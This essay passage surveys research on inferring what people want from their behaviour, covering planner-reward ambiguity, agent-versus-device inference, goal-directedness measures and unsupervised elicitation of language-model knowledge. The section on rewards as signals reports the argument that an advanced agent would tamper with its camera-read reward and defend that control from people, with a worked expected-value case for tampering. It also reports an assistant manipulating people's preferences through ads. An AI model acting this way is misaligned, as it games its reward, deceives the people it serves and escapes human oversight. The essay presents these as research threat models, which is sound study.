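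The critics seem right that the conjecture is open. But even if the true pair is the shortest, as they claim, the reversed pair is at most c bits longer, and the size of the gap depends on the language. There may also be no true pair. If the shortest account of a brain has dozens of interacting parts, someone has to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

### How people infer each other's wants

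People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Most of us would accept the friend's account of Ann and find the reversed one absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result also applies to human observers, so people must share normative assumptions in addition to a preference for simplicity. One such assumption might be that someone who has time to think usually picks what she likes.

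If that is correct, the assumptions exist and a designer could in principle build them in, but writing them down may be hard. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging rationality to social skills, which feel easy to us but are very complex to specify as an algorithm.

### Reading the algorithm

A learner might do better if it could look at how a person makes decisions as well as what she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation.

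Her algorithm could show whether she is trying to win. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below a half. Both versions call, but anyone who reads them can see that she is trying to win only in the first.

This works only if the reader knows what each part of the algorithm represents. A variable named "chance of winning" is easy to interpret, but a group of neurons has no label. The natural latents in the previous section might help identify what some groups of neurons represent. The reader would still need to assume that a system wants to win if it calls when it estimates a high chance of winning. That normative assumption is simple, but it does not come from the code.

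### Agents and devices

Before asking what a system wants, we could ask whether it makes sense to say it wants anything. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. A device is a system we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one we describe by a goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to predict with physics than by assuming it wants to reach the ground. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal, which is to win, than by its rule, which is a huge list of numbers. A thermostat falls between the two.

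With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behavior averaged over possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over possible devices. Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a grid that contained walls and four colored balloons. The devices chose each move from the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. The agents tried to reach one of the balloons and took a best step except for some proportion of errors.

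| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The method thus recognizes a goal even when the agent pursues it clumsily, but its results depend heavily on the assumed planner. In another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it, and went to the green one. The odds favored an agent over a device by about 700 trillion to 1 when the researchers allowed agents to change goals, but favored a device by about a trillion to 1 when they did not.

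Orseau and colleagues also left out the reversed explanations, in which an agent wants to avoid a balloon but plans so badly that it keeps walking toward one. Their agents could have any error rate, but every goal on the list was to reach a balloon. Leaving out the reversed explanations is reasonable, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

A universal prior would also blur the distinction between agents and devices. A device can be any program, including one that contains a goal and a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a fixed interpreter to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting running time as well. But their method doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. They would offset this by penalizing long goals more heavily.

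### Measuring goal-directedness

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed a measure that would reject the greedy pair. A policy has a score of at least g if there is some utility function U and some set of beliefs for which

complexity of any policy that does as well ≥ complexity of U + complexity of the beliefs + g

One version of her complexity measure counts computing time and memory as well as program length. Suppose the goal of chess and suitable beliefs about opponents have a combined complexity of 2,000 bits, and no policy simpler than 50,000 bits plays as well as a given chess program. The program's score is then at least 48,000. But a utility function that rewards Ann for doing whatever she does is about as complex as her policy, so it yields a score near zero.

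Kosoy conjectured that a policy with a high enough score has essentially one goal, meaning that any two utility functions that explain it well lead to nearly the same behavior. If true, this would contradict Armstrong's view for highly capable agents. She later said that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false but that another version might work.

Her measure avoids the reversed pair because it considers only goals that the policy achieves well. That restriction is plausible for a chess program. It is less helpful with people, whose mistakes are the source of the problem. Ann's hurried order, for example, would count as evidence that she likes tea.

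*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning to develop another measure, and gives algorithms for computing it. The measure can score a system's behavior against a known utility function. This is useful for testing a hypothesis about what a system is pursuing, but someone has to propose the hypothesis first.

### How far a few labels go

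If only a few explanations fit a person's behavior, a little direct information might be enough to choose between them. Suppose Ann tells the assistant that she would have enjoyed coffee more. If the assistant believes her, this one label rules out the indifferent, greedy and reversed pairs in the table. That leaves the friend's pair and the anti-greedy pair, which implies that Ann always does what she likes least. A second label, from an occasion when she got what she wanted, rules out the anti-greedy pair.

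However, the greedy pair can be made to fit the labels by adding exceptions: Ann wants whatever she does, except that in this café she wants coffee. As the first section described, rules with exceptions remain plausible under a simplicity prior. Suppose each exception takes 20 bits and the friend's pair is 10,000 bits longer than the greedy one. The prior will then favor the greedy pair with exceptions until the assistant has 500 labels from occasions when Ann didn't do what she wanted. Other labels don't count because the greedy pair already fits them without an exception.

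The number of labels needed therefore depends on the conjecture. If the true pair is at least as short as its rivals, a few labels may be enough. If it is a million bits longer, the assistant would need 50,000 labels about Ann's mistakes, and she may not know about most of those mistakes.

### Rewards as signals

Rewards have a similar ambiguity, even when people send them honestly. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagined a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent could hypothesize that its reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit all the data so far, and simplicity gives no strong reason to prefer the one the agent's designers intended.

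The agent could find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a 10% probability, usually earns a reward of 0.6 a day, and has 1,000 days left. The paper would add 0.4 a day, or 400 in total, if the hypothesis is right, and lose the agent one day's reward if it is wrong. The expected gain is 0.1 × 400 − 0.9 × 0.6, or about 39, so the agent should try it.

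Rewards reach the agent through the camera, so whenever the camera and the box disagree, the test will support the camera hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to take control of its reward signal and then protect that control from people. Their argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis. A designer could try to build in such a bias, but that would also be human input.

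An assistant that infers rewards from behavior can also tamper with its evidence by changing the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they love the products. In their model, an assistant may have reason to do this deliberately. If it thinks there is even a small chance that people's altered behavior reflects what they really want, it may gain by giving them wants that are easy to satisfy.

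### Looking for truth inside a language model

Language models seem to offer a way around these problems, because they were trained on a lot of text about what people want and believe. Researchers have tried to extract judgements from them without giving examples of correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Collin Burns and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method, contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

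The method puts each question to a model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations, which are the numbers inside the network. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability, to minimize

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that outputs 50% for everything. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that outputs 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25.

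The formula gives the same loss to a probe that answers 0.1 and 0.9 as to one that answers 0.9 and 0.1, so it has the same ambiguity as the reversed pair. It can separate statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Researchers have to identify the true group some other way, usually by checking against known answers.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) identified a deeper problem with the method. The paper proves that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could assign 1 and 0 to the "yes" and "no" versions of every question with an even number of letters, and 0 and 1 for the rest. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, even though the probe doesn't track truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, which depends on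 the inductive biases of the method and the model.

The trained probes often detected the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to detect her opinion rather than the tone of the review.

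In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but left out her answer to the question. Almost half the probes still matched the answer she would have given. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect better methods too. A model that predicts internet text has to represent what many groups and individuals believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

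### Training a model on its own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that are easy to predict from one another. It scores the set by

α · Σ log P(label i | example i, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where P comes from a model trained only to predict text, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it. The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels.

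| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check solutions to math problems | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spot common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | One person's judgement of each pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

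People scored only about 60% on the blog posts. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained a reward model on the system's own labels for 5,000 pairs of replies, then used it to train the assistant. The assistant got about the same average rating from a stronger reward model as an assistant trained with professional human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code.

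This is the best evidence so far that a system can make useful value judgements without labeled examples. But the model had already been trained on human text, and Wen and colleagues describe their method as drawing out concepts the model already has. In one of their examples, the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the opposites of both. Labeling the first two true and their opposites false is coherent, but so is reversing all four labels. The method selects the first set because of how people use the word "harmless" in the model's training text.

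Wen and colleagues also found that the method did no better than guessing when the text didn't contain the answer. They invented someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. They accept that people would still need to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, connects this with simplicity. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to a set of behaviors, so the most coherent set is the one with the shortest description under that model. The paper proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the model approximates whatever generates the data well. The pretrained model thus serves as the reference machine, and people wrote most of its training data.

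### Harder tests in 2026

The standard tests may have been too easy for these methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with complications that real tasks are likely to have. They tested prompts and probes on Llama models, including a related method that takes less compute than Wen's, but did not fine-tune the models as Wen and colleagues had.

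When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

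Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political value claims, such as typical liberal or conservative positions. Ideally, a method would give extreme scores to the math and middling scores to the political claims. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the math, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both. Every method that worked without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%. These methods therefore scored the value claims confidently and did little to distinguish them from the math.

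The same study provides evidence on whether a few easy labels can replace many hard ones. A probe trained only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger could also help detect malicious computer commands. Given one safe and one malicious sequence, it ranked them correctly 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On the political statements, however, probes trained on the same easy labels also followed political leaning. Combining easy labels with consistency helped in some tests, but no combination was reliable.

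### What would settle the matter

Researchers could test Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture on artificial agents, for which the true planner and reward are known. They would build small agents with deliberate biases, such as taking the first option when short of time, and search for the shortest planner-reward pairs that reproduce each agent's behavior. If the true pair was usually the shortest in several unrelated programming languages, the critics' case would be much stronger. If degenerate pairs were usually shorter, and by a wider margin as the biases became more intricate, the conjecture would probably hold for people too. Researchers would need to compare the true pair with the reversed pair separately. If the shorter of the two varied by language, simplicity could not be what makes us sure that Ann likes coffee.

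The useful measurement is how many labels an assistant needs to serve people's wishes correctly when their habits and wishes differ. Tests in which people mostly do what they want would not be very informative, because an assistant that merely copied their habits would also pass.

Language models need a different experiment, since their training text already contains human judgements. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without statements about what is good, harmful or desirable, but with descriptions of what people did. They would then apply Wen's method to both models and compare the results with the judgements of people who had not written any of the text. If the second model still recovered those judgements without swapping good and bad, behavior and simplicity would have revealed more about what people want than Armstrong and Mindermann expect. If its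 labels were coherent but as likely to be reversed as correct, the first model's success would have come from the judgements in its training text.
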